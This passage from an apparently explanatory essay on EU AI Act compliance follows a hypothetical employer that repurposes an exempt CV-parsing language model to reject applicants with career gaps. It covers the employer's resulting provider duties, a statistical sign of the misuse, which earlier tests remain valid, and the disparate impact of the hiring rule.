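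Providers who want to avoid new assessments have a reason to write broad statements of intended use. Extending version C to warehouse jobs may be a change of purpose if its statement covers only entry-level shop jobs, but may not be if the statement covers "retail jobs". The best defence against overly broad statements is to require test results for everything they cover.

### An employer rejects applicants by version B's texts

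Suppose that in spring 2028 a construction firm with 10,000 applicants a year tells its recruiters to reject any applicant if the text from version B shows more than a year without a job. The recruiters open each CV for a second, because they can't enter a decision in the software without doing so. Version B was exempt from the high-risk tier, and its maker neither allows nor advertises this use.

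Version B has the same techno-function at this firm as everywhere else, since it still turns a CV into a list. Only the use has changed, but the tool is now hard to call merely preparatory because its output determines who is rejected. This supports Ferrario's warning that the techno-function isn't enough to regulate language models.

The firm has to notice first. Its managers wrote the rule, so they know about the new use, even if they don't know its legal effect. The Act gives the maker no duty to monitor an exempt tool, but if the maker hosts the software, it may see the signal sooner than the firm's lawyers do. Very quick decisions are one sign, but a sudden link between career gaps and rejections is better evidence. Suppose the firm used to reject 65% of applicants with gaps, and last month it rejected 19 out of 20. If the true rate were still 65%, the chance of 19 or more rejections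 would be

20 × 0.65<sup>19</sup> × 0.35 + 0.65<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.002,

or about one in 500. Twenty applicants are enough for a warning, but only if somebody recorded the earlier rate.

The firm is now very likely the provider of a high-risk system. It needs risk management, technical documentation, a conformity assessment and monitoring, and as the system's user it also has the deployer's duties. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission describes the transitional rule as covering high-risk systems already on the market. Version B wasn't high-risk then, so the firm may not succeed if it argues that the rule protects it because version B was on the market before December 2027 and its design hasn't changed. The maker keeps its duties towards its other customers. Whether the maker must help the firm depends on how clearly it ruled out high-risk uses.

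Some of the maker's earlier tests are still good:

| Earlier test | Is it still valid? | What the firm has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Version B refuses Polish and seven-page CVs | Yes | Nothing |
| 299 texts without a missing job | Yes as a measurement, but the threshold is too low | Test far more texts |
| Dates match the CV | Yes, but the texts may give only years | Get months, or drop the rule |
| Recruiters notice planted errors | No, because they no longer read the CVs | Repeat the test with the new procedure |
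| Rejection rates for different groups | Nobody tested this, because the texts weren't for deciding | Compare the groups |

The 299 texts supported a failure rate below 1%, which is adequate for navigating a CV. Suppose half of all missing jobs create a false gap, and the firm wants no more than five people a year to lose their chance because of one. The share of texts with a missing job must then be below 5 / (0.5 × 10,000) = 0.1%. To support that with 95% confidence, the firm needs 2,995 texts with no failures, about ten times as many.

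A more basic problem is that the text may give only years for each job. If one job ended in 2016 and the next began in 2017, the gap could be a day or nearly two years, so even an accurate text may not show whether the applicant breaks the firm's rule.

Even if version B copies every date correctly, the firm's hiring rule will still reject some groups more often than others, because people who took time off to raise children or recover from an illness have more gaps in their work history. The firm can find this out only by testing the rule, which was not part of the product the maker tested.
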